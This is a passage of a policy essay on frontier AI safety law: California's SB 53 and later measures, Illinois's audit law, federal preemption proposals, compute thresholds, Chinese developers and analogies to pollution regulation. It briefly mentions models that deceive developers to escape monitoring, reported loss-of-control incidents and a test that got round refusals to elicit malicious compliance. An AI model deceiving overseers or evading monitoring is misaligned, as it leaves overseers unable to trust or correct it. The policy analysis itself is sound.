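California has since considered going further than Illinois. Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, make audits easier to obtain but don't require them. Moses points out that although an assessment under Senate Bill 813 is voluntary, a court may treat it as relevant if someone later sues the company for harm. Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029.

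On 18 September, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom told state agencies to work out whether verification should be compulsory. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible amendments:

- placing independent verifiers inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
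- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind that developers had recently reported

The order also set deadlines, starting in May 2027, for putting the two new laws into practice, but it imposed no obligations on developers. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

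The agency's report came out on 18 November, two days after the deadline, and went beyond the order. The order had mentioned verifying companies' own documents, but the Governor of California now proposed that the state set baseline standards and that outsiders test models against them. An auditor could then measure a vague framework against state standards, which Illinois lacks.

None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that Newsom planned another order to let agencies prepare for laws that have not passed. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

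This is fairly good evidence that a procedural floor can rise. *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 "will not, and should not" be the last word on governing advanced AI, and California's government is acting as if it agrees. But the break-ins influenced Newsom more than anything companies had published under SB 53. Without the break-ins, the floor might well have stayed where it was.

### OpenAI's blueprint

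OpenAI published its plan for a federal law, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), at the start of June 2026, days after Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 and a month before Pritzker signed it. The plan describes a national framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" in the three states' laws. According to a clause-by-clause analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, meaning that federal law would override theirs. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".

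From Illinois's perspective, OpenAI helped raise the legal minimum and then proposed taking away the states' power to raise it again. But the blueprint would also require new models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. None of the three states requires such an evaluation.

It is doubtful that the evaluation would constrain developers much, because CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. With too few staff, CAISI would miss many deadlines. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days later and modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

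The Institute for Security and Technology worries most that preemption can take effect on the day a law does, while evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors will take years to develop. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", on which several of its duties depend. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. If Congress enacted the blueprint all at once, the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked, and the minimum requirements would for a time be weaker than they are now.

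### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Two days after the blueprint, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long, and two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft is the most developed version of the bargain in OpenAI's blueprint, which offers federal minimum standards in exchange for preempting state laws.

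Bullock says some of its transparency rules repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Its audit requirements go well beyond Illinois's, as the comparison with Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows.

| | Illinois, SB 315 | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly | Every six months, with extra audits on demand, for example after an incident |
| Who may audit | Any independent party with "demonstrated competence" | Organisations with a federal licence |
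| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law, including the company's own framework | Compliance, and whether the company's measures are adequate |
| Detailed rules | Only what the statute contains | CAISI and the Department of Commerce can write them |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation for each day |
| State laws on AI development | Unaffected | Blocked for three years |

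The adequacy test would close the gap that Wisor described, and licensing would partly answer both TechNet's objection and Bullock's worry about lenient auditors. Commerce could also set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks and model cards. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework he considers barebones but lawful under SB 53. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide, but a federal rule could require it.

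The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is better in that it doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so a developer would have to report stolen weights within 15 days even if no harm followed. It is worse in that it omits models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may be milder than those in the state laws, which don't clearly cap the total for a continuing violation. I think the draft's daily penalties would be stronger in practice. A company that left a breach uncorrected for 100 days could owe $100 million under the draft, while under SB 53 a court might well count a single violation and stop at $1 million.

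Bullock also finds no clear penalty in the draft for a developer that receives a damning audit and does nothing about it, although CAISI could penalise one for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records.

### What preemption would cost

The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and it defines development to include safety tests before release and the decision to release. It would almost certainly block all three state frontier laws. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and rules about how companies offer a finished model to the public.

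States couldn't easily avoid this by wording their laws differently. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court considered a Californian ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the court held that the ban amounted to regulating slaughterhouses and struck it down. By the same logic, a state that banned the sale of unaudited models would in effect be telling developers how to build them.

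Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would preempt future state laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI safety laws, and he expects them to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. Preempting those laws might leave the country with an inadequate framework from 2026 "indefinitely".

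A simple calculation shows what the exchange depends on. Suppose that the state floor stands at *s* and rises by *g* a year, while a federal law fixes the floor at *f* for three years. The state floor would be *s*, then *s* + *g*, then *s* + 2*g*, which averages *s* + *g*. The federal law gives a higher average only if

*f* > *s* + *g*

To be an improvement over three years, a fixed federal floor has to start more than a year's progress ahead of the states. If the states are at 6 and rising by one point a year, a federal floor of 6.5 is better in the first year but worse on average over the three. If a federal agency could raise the floor by half a point a year, any starting level above 6.5 would be enough.

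The draft's audits are arguably more than a year ahead of Illinois's. But in November, five months after Obernolte and Trahan published it, California was discussing state-set standards and emergency shutdowns, and the draft's frontier rules include neither. The states may not keep moving that fast. New York retreated in 2025, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, so courts might stop some state rules even if Congress does nothing.

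Waiting for a better federal law also has a drawback. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock takes this as a sign that when Congress doesn't act, the executive branch will issue case-by-case orders under powers meant for other things, with no due process for the company. He wants Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption, ideally one that replaces only the three state frontier laws with stronger versions of the same duties.

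### After the November elections

Neither proposal has become law. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main parts as model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Its sponsors want national standards instead of differing state rules, so it probably also preempts some state law. By mid-September House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by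 early January lapse and must be reintroduced.

Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Within weeks, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced another bipartisan plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees the veto as an opportunity for lighter rules.

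The veto also makes preemption hard to avoid. The administration spent months trying to override state AI safety laws, so a Democratic Congress that wants Trump's signature on stronger federal duties may have to offer preemption in return. The outcome will then depend on how broad the preemption is and how long it lasts. Opinion in Congress has at least moved against preempting state laws with nothing in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

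### The White House accord

Meanwhile, on 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that needed no action by Congress or the states. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

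On paper, this is the fastest rise of all, with auditors due a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The list also includes the two companies least likely to have volunteered. Meta refused to sign any part of the European code, and the framework that xAI, now part of SpaceX, adopted in June has no passage on outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If SpaceX does hire an independent auditor this month, the accord will have changed xAI's practice on outside assessment more than SB 53 did in eleven months.

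It is too early to say whether it will. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first auditors may start work without an agreed standard. The accord also covers only the companies that agreed to it, whereas SB 315 will cover any developer above its thresholds. A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise to the President but does not break the law. Still, a company that wants federal contracts could fear his displeasure more than a $1 million fine. The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, and twelve of the twenty signatories produced a framework.

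A voluntary accord can't preempt state law, but it might weaken the case for state law by letting opponents argue that the problem is already solved. It could also affect Illinois through SB 315, which lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements if the state's agency finds the federal standard substantially equivalent. If the administration publishes its minimum standards as guidance, companies will have a reason to ask Illinois to accept them. The agency can refuse, so this clause protects Illinois's minimum requirements better than preemption would.

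### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Of these mechanisms, only preemption can turn a minimum standard into a legal maximum. But Congress could instead override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one and leave states free to require more. Illinois could then keep its audits, and California could add shutdown powers. Developers would dislike this because they want a single set of rules. Congress could compromise by preempting each state duty only once the federal version is working, which would also prevent the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology fears.

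If Congress chooses a ceiling, it matters a lot whether a regulator can raise it. Under SB 53 only the legislature can add to the list of subjects, and Illinois's auditing rules are limited to what the statute contains. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee Californian software companies closely. The federal draft gives CAISI and Commerce far more power, but an unwilling agency could leave the minimum quality very low for as long as the states are shut out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

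Review dates give lawmakers a chance to act when the regulator won't. SB 53 calls for yearly recommendations on its definitions, and the federal draft would do the same from 2028, but nobody has to adopt them, and they concern whom the law covers more than what it requires. Some pollution laws require the regulator to revisit the standard itself at fixed intervals. The federal draft's firmest deadline is that preemption would expire after three years, and states would regain their powers unless Congress voted to extend it. By then the largest companies would have built their compliance around a single federal rule and would have good reason to ask for an extension.

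A standard can also rise without a new decision if its wording refers to current best practice, as the European code's state-of-the-art clause does. The three American laws contain weaker versions of this device. They require developers to describe how they use industry best practice, but a company that uses little of it can comply by explaining why. Illinois comes closest to the European clause by requiring audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely create them. If the first audits, in 2028, are strict, later auditors will have to match them, but if they are lenient, every developer will be able to cite them as the accepted standard.

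## Developers the laws do not reach

Stricter audits or higher minimum standards do not affect developers that the law does not cover. SB 53 deliberately excludes most AI developers. In finding (k), the legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law uses compute and revenue thresholds to separate the two groups, and New York and Illinois followed the same approach.

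### Two thresholds

The text in AGORA defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. An affiliate's revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI.

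| Provision of SB 53 | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Basic report with each new model | Every frontier developer |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | Large ones only |
| Results of risk assessments in the transparency report | Large ones only |
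| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Large ones only |

So a frontier developer with little revenue has duties but does not face the law's own fine. The Attorney General might still sue it under California's general law against unlawful business practices. A California Assembly analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold, from $100 million to $500 million, among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

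Brookings estimated that five to eight companies were covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also wrongly stated that no existing model came within several orders of magnitude of the compute threshold. In 2024, Meta had reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, over a third of the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, which is above the threshold.

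Most leading American developers no longer publish such figures. Several Chinese developers publish enough for anyone to make a rough estimate, because training takes about six operations for each active parameter (a number the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
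|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Zhipu's GLM-4.5 (2025) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4% |

The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The four companies have also since released larger models. But SB 53 would apply to a successor only if it took more than twenty times as much computing to train as the models in the estimates.

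### Four kinds of developer

The large American developers easily meet the revenue test. xAI's own sales were small in 2025, but by then it owned the social network X, whose advertising revenue counted towards the total. SpaceX's revenue has also counted since February 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the laws reach Safe Superintelligence, because nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a model above the threshold. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. If it had trained such a model and used it only internally, it would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public. It would not have to produce a framework or summaries of internal risks, and it would not need even a basic report until it released a model. This is a strange result,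 because the legislators had worried about models that companies use internally before release.

In its June proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) suggested a test that would close this gap. The law would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A rich laboratory without customers could then be covered because of its spending.

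Alibaba's revenue is well over $100 billion a year, so it would become a large frontier developer under California's statute as soon as it started training a model meant to exceed the compute threshold. It may already have done so, but this is hard to check because it did not disclose the active parameters of its largest Qwen3 model. The statute's definitions do not exempt foreign companies. California would still need a court with jurisdiction over Alibaba, and the company's US cloud business would help establish that.

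Moonshot, a much smaller laboratory, publishes its models' weights. SB 53 treats that as deployment, since it lets other people use, modify and copy the model. But a developer below the compute threshold has no duties, regardless of how it releases its models or how much it earns. If Moonshot crossed the threshold, whether it counted as a "large" developer would depend on its revenue and on who controls it. Alibaba reported owning about 36% of the company in 2024, which may not amount to control. DeepSeek has the same founder and main owner as High-Flyer, a hedge fund, so an increase in the fund's revenue could make DeepSeek a "large" developer.

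An American company that builds on a Chinese model could also fall outside the law. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and an American firm adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company has used that many operations itself. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", so arguably the product would be a frontier model but neither company would be a frontier developer.

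### Leaders' models below the line

The compute threshold may miss many of the leaders' models too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

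*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a social media clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This matters because SB 53 counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a figure for the first stage alone would prove little.

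It is less clear how Anthropic counts computation across successive versions of a model. Suppose a first training run takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the law does not cover the model. If the developer later spends 2 × 10²⁵ on an update, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the updated version is a frontier model, even though the update was small. Kaplan's figures match the legal definition only if Anthropic adds up versions this way.

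SB 53 does not mention distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The computing used for the larger model probably does not count toward the smaller model's total, because the smaller model is a new one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have explicitly covered some distilled models.

Anthropic has not said which Claude models are below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. He had earlier estimated the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶, but lowered that figure after Kaplan's disclosure. If a close observer can be wrong by a factor of three or more, outsiders can't reliably tell which models the law covers.

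Anthropic remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained one model above the threshold, but nearly all of SB 53's duties concern frontier models. For a model below the threshold, the law requires no transparency report and no summary of internal risks. If that model caused a serious incident, the law would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to.

Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway, so readers may see no difference. Anthropic had predicted that under SB 53 leading developers could not quietly abandon such practices, but the law would let them stop publishing cards for models below the threshold. A developer can close this gap by extending the framework it publishes under the law to less compute-intensive models, as Meta has done for some of its own, since it must comply with that framework.

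Brookings reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure does not look like evidence of that. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that its models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. A company trying to avoid the law would have no reason to stay far below the threshold. Anthropic would also gain little by avoiding the reporting requirement, because it publishes the report anyway.

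Nor is money the obstacle. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At 40% efficiency, a run at the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs roughly $140 million. According to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. One run at the threshold would have taken about 1.4% of that. The rest can go on experiments, other models and serving customers, none of which brings a model closer to the legal line.

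### A line that moves by standing still

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then cut the computing needed to about a third. If he is right, a developer using those methods could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the computing needed to about a third of the threshold. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models every year, including those of developers that are catching up.

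The law firm Cravath (2026) adds that the count depends on a model's architecture, its training method and whether it learns from images and audio as well as text. Two models with the same count can have very different capabilities.

California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's statement. Under the statute, it should prefer tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Companies can apply a compute test before training because they plan their training runs in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

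The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. This covers more developers, but the lower threshold will become outdated in the same way. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, since the computing power needed to build a dangerous model may fall. But somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do, and a developer outside the law has no duty to run the tests.

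OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects what the computing achieved, so better methods would not make these limits outdated as quickly. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would ignore that stage, which SB 53 counts.

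### What Chinese developers publish

None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from a Chinese company. Zhipu promised one in Seoul but had not published it by July 2026. Chinese developers do publish technical reports, which mostly describe capabilities and training methods.

DeepSeek went furthest in 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature*, with a safety evaluation in the supplement. Leading developers rarely submit their models to peer review. DeepSeek judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an external filter for risky exchanges, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with automated attacks in categories such as crime and privacy, and reported the results alongside those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Alibaba released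 Qwen3Guard, a set of separate models that detect harmful requests and answers. These are real safety measures, but they do not amount to a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a plan for what happens when a model crosses one.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap by testing published weights, which doesn't require the developer's permission. In September 2025 the federal testing body CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI had an interest in the comparison, but other researchers can repeat such tests, whereas they cannot check a confidential summary sent to California officials.

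Chinese developers also face binding rules at home. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register algorithms and pass security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. Brookings calls China's approach "more prescriptive and centralized" than California's. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee recommended that models refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they ought not to answer, while SB 53 sets no such threshold. But the Chinese tests deal largely with political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and the 2023 rules do not apply to services offered only abroad.

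On catastrophic risk, China has relied on voluntary documents:

- In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised safety teams, tests by simulated attackers and more transparency.
- In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning thresholds and red lines for dangerous capabilities.
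- In September 2025 the standards committee issued the second version of a national governance framework, which covers loss of control and misuse of knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Chinese institutions therefore know the practices that SB 53 copied, and one of them has written a similar framework. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are not legally required to adopt one. American developers were in roughly the same position before 2026, except that the leading ones had adopted frameworks voluntarily.

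### Whether customers move

If a law makes covered developers slower or more expensive, customers may switch to developers outside it. Suppose that all use starts with covered developers at an average safety level of 6, that the law raises them to 7, and that outsiders stand at 2. If a share *m* of use moves outside because of the law, average safety still improves as long as

7(1 − *m*) + 2*m* > 6

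which means that *m* is below 20%. If the law raises covered developers only to 6.1, a shift of about 2.4% is enough to cancel the gain. A weak law thus has less room for error, although it also gives customers less reason to leave.

American companies are adopting Chinese models, reportedly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend on 20 November 2026, which The Record describes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years.

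Given the timing, safety laws are unlikely to have caused companies to adopt Chinese models. In October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. When DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1.

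Compliance costs are tiny compared with such a gap. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue spent $10 million a year on complying with SB 53 and passed the full cost on to customers, a $60 price would rise to $60.06. The law also has little to do with customisation. SB 53 does not stop an American developer from publishing weights, and Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights closed had commercial advantages.

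The argument would be stronger against a law that delayed releases or required safeguards that users notice. If a model keeps refusing a security researcher's legitimate requests, the researcher has a reason to switch to a model without filters. But so far American developers have mostly chosen such safeguards themselves, so repealing SB 53 would not lead that researcher to switch back.

Buyers and investors may also push startups below the thresholds to adopt safety practices voluntarily. Brookings expects them to start asking routinely for transparency reports and risk assessments. Some venture investors have complained about the cost of meeting such indirect expectations, which suggests that they take the possibility seriously. But the companies in the House report chose their models without any such document produced under a law like SB 53, so the pressure does not seem strong yet.

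### Behind the frontier

Supporters of the thresholds reasonably reply that new dangers should appear first in the most capable models, so a law that covers the leading developers gives everyone else some warning. If a leading developer finds that its model can help to build a biological weapon, governments and other companies have time to prepare before the followers catch up. Exempting smaller companies also spares them costs that a large company would hardly notice.

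Whether this reply holds depends on what people do with the time. A model becomes dangerous when it reaches a certain capability, whether or not a better model exists by then. The leader may get there first and have filters, monitoring and the power to cut off users. A follower that publishes its model's weights some months later may have none of these, and it cannot take the model back. In that case the follower could create more risk than the leader.

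In finding (n) of SB 53, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The finding imposes no duty and sets no test for when such legislation is needed. The yearly review of the statute's definitions does not solve this problem, because the statute requires the Department of Technology to keep them focused on models and developers at the frontier.

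The baseline standards that the Governor of California proposed in November would extend minimum requirements beyond frontier developers. They could bind Safe Superintelligence, and perhaps Alibaba through its American business. They would have less effect on a laboratory with no presence in the United States. An emergency shutdown order to Moonshot could not delete the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

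## Air pollution, chemical safety and the economics of minimum standards

The AI laws are new, but other industries have had rules that copy their better companies for longer. The United States has used such rules to limit toxic air pollution since 1990, and the American chemical industry has had a voluntary safety code since 1989. Economists have measured the code's effects. They also have two theories of what happens to a leading company when the law sets a minimum that it already meets.

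### Limits taken from the cleanest plants

Before 1990, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit each toxic pollutant to a level that protected health with an ample margin of safety. For many carcinogens nobody could name a safe level, and in twenty years EPA set limits for only seven pollutants. Congress rewrote the law in 1990, and under the new section 112(d) EPA starts from what the cleanest plants in an industry already achieve and makes the others match it. Legislators have a similar problem with AI, since experts can't agree on how much risk a model poses but can often say what the most careful developers do about it.

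The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which EPA has data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, EPA uses the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose that 50 plants make the same chemical and that a typical one emits 8 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product. Twelve percent of 50 is six plants, and the cleanest six emit 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 kilograms. The limit can then be no higher than

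(1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 2

Only four of the 50 plants already comply, so even two of the six cleanest have to improve. The typical plant must cut its emissions by three-quarters, and any new plant must meet a limit of 1. EPA may consider costs when it decides whether to go beyond these minimums, but it may not use costs to justify weakening them.

The statute also excludes plants that have only just reached the lowest achievable rate. If this removes one of the plants at 1 and a plant at 4 takes its place, the limit rises to 2.5. So competitors do not all have to match a pioneer's newest equipment immediately.

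Section 112(d) copies the leaders' results, whereas SB 53 copied only their list of subjects, so the pollution rule binds nearly everyone.

In 2012 EPA published limits of this kind for power plants that burn coal or oil. By its estimate, their mercury emissions in 2017 were 86% below the 2010 level. Part of the fall came from burning less coal, because natural gas had become cheap. Coal-fired generation fell by about 35% in those years, which alone would have left 65% of the mercury. Only 14% remained, so emissions per unit of electricity fell by roughly

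1 − 0.14 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 78%

Some states had their own mercury rules, so the federal limits do not explain the whole cut either. But a cut of that size in seven years is far more than anyone can trace to SB 53 so far.

### How the limits can tighten

A limit based on the best plants of 1995 could easily become a reason to stay at that level. The act has three protections against this. EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary" in light of new practices and technology. Within eight years of setting a standard, it must also check whether the remaining pollution is too dangerous. For carcinogens, it must set a further standard if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still one in a million or more. States also remain free to set stricter limits, whereas the federal AI draft would not allow stricter state rules for three years.

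The eight-year review does not reliably tighten the standard. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that EPA need not recalculate the average of the best plants each time, so the standard does not rise automatically as the leaders improve. For power plants, EPA decided in 2020 that no change was necessary. In 2024 it reversed that decision and cut the main limit for toxic metals from coal plants by two-thirds. In 2025, under a new president, it proposed to undo the cut. EPA has also missed many of its deadlines.

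Still, the law requires EPA to carry out the reviews, and environmental groups have repeatedly sued to force it to carry out overdue ones. SB 53 imposes no comparable duty to revise its requirements.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered, and in 1989 its American trade association made a code called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The code has ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

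The code's design resembles SB 53's. Coglianese and Nash (2006) explain in *Management-Based Strategies* that the code requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans and train staff, but doesn't set a level of performance or specify a technology. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in a report signed by the chief executive. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in its first decade the association expelled no company for falling short of the code.

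*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution. It used the emissions data that American plants have had to report publicly since 1987, and followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. The association had only 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Raw totals would have been misleading because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others and big plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then calculated how much a plant of each size and type would normally emit in a given year and compared this with the plant's actual emissions. Finally, they asked whether members improved faster from year to year than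 non-members.

In the simpler statistical model, the code's members improved more slowly than other companies. In a stricter model, which allows for fixed differences between companies, the gap was not statistically significant. But that model depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't show much either way. King and Lenox were confident only that the code had no positive effect on its members relative to others.

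They also found that the companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type. Membership may have attracted companies that needed to protect their reputations, and outsiders could not easily tell them from the rest. This is another reason to be careful with lists of signatories, such as those of the Seoul commitments and the European code.

The industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Requiring companies to publish their emissions may also have helped, though King and Lenox did not test this. If it did help, that would be encouraging for disclosure laws such as SB 53, although chemical plants report pounds of named substances, while AI developers mostly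 report on plans and tests they choose themselves.

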